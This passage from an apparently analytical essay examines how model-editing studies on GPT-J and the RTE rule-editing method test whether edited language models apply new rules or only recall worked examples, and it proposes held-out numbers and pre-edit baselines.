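It evidently did for agreement between the forms. In the published example, the edit changes how the model completes "The geometric mean of two numbers can be described as", and the test uses the same words. A right answer shows that the model retained the edit, not that it derived the description from the formula.

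The numerical test is better, but in its published example the correct answer happens to match one already given in the edit. The edit includes the case of 16 and 9, whose answer is 5. The test asks about 12 and 13, which also add up to 25, so the answer is 5 again. The score alone therefore couldn't distinguish applying the new formula from recalling the earlier answer. GPT-J did more than recall, since it put the new numbers into the new formula and wrote out √(12 + 13) = √25.

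The other published example is harder to interpret. An edit replaces the law of refraction with n₁ − sin θ₁ = n₂ − sin θ₂. Given n₁ = 1.5, sin θ₁ = 0.5 and n₂ = 1.2, the edited model answered 0.2, which is correct under the new law, without showing any working. But when a reworded question asked for the law itself, the model gave a different, garbled formula. If the numerical example in the edit also had the answer 0.2, the model could have remembered it instead of applying the law.

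A held-out case needs numbers that give each explanation its own answer. For the geometric mean, 36 and 64 would do:

| Answer | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| 48 | The model still uses the old rule, √(36 × 64) |
| 10 | It uses the new rule, √(36 + 64) |
| 5 | It recalls the case from the edit |

The researchers would also need to edit in the formula alone, because a correct answer of 10 is weaker evidence that the model learned the rule if the edit included a worked example to imitate. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) sets a suitable standard for an unseen question, which must appear in neither the edit nor any earlier training example.

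RTE comes closer to meeting this standard, because its edits contain only rules and its test rules were not used for training. In the medical part, the training and test sets may still share drug classes. There are 3,186 rules about 480 classes, more than six per class, so a random split would put many classes in both sets. The networks could then have been trained on a case about another of warfarin's properties.

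### What the models knew beforehand

Neither of the rule-editing studies includes a full establish phase. Zhou and colleagues required their rules to be true, so a model could have learned many of them already. Their closest equivalent to a pre-edit record is the run without RTE's prefix, which in effect tests the unedited model. That run scored 4.0% on the cases, but F1 counts shared words, so an unedited model could describe warfarin's effects correctly in different words and still score low. RTE's training also taught it how the benchmark's answers are usually worded. Filling the RuleBank with irrelevant rules and testing again would show how much of the rise to 39.3% came from that.

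Wang, Zhao and colleagues show a few answers from before the edits but don't score the models on the original rules. When GPT-J had to find the geometric mean of 12 and 13 before the edit, it wrote "12 x 13 = 156" and concluded that the result lies between 12 and 13, without calculating it. That answer would have failed an establish phase, and the edit would then count as teaching GPT-J a rule rather than changing one it could already apply.
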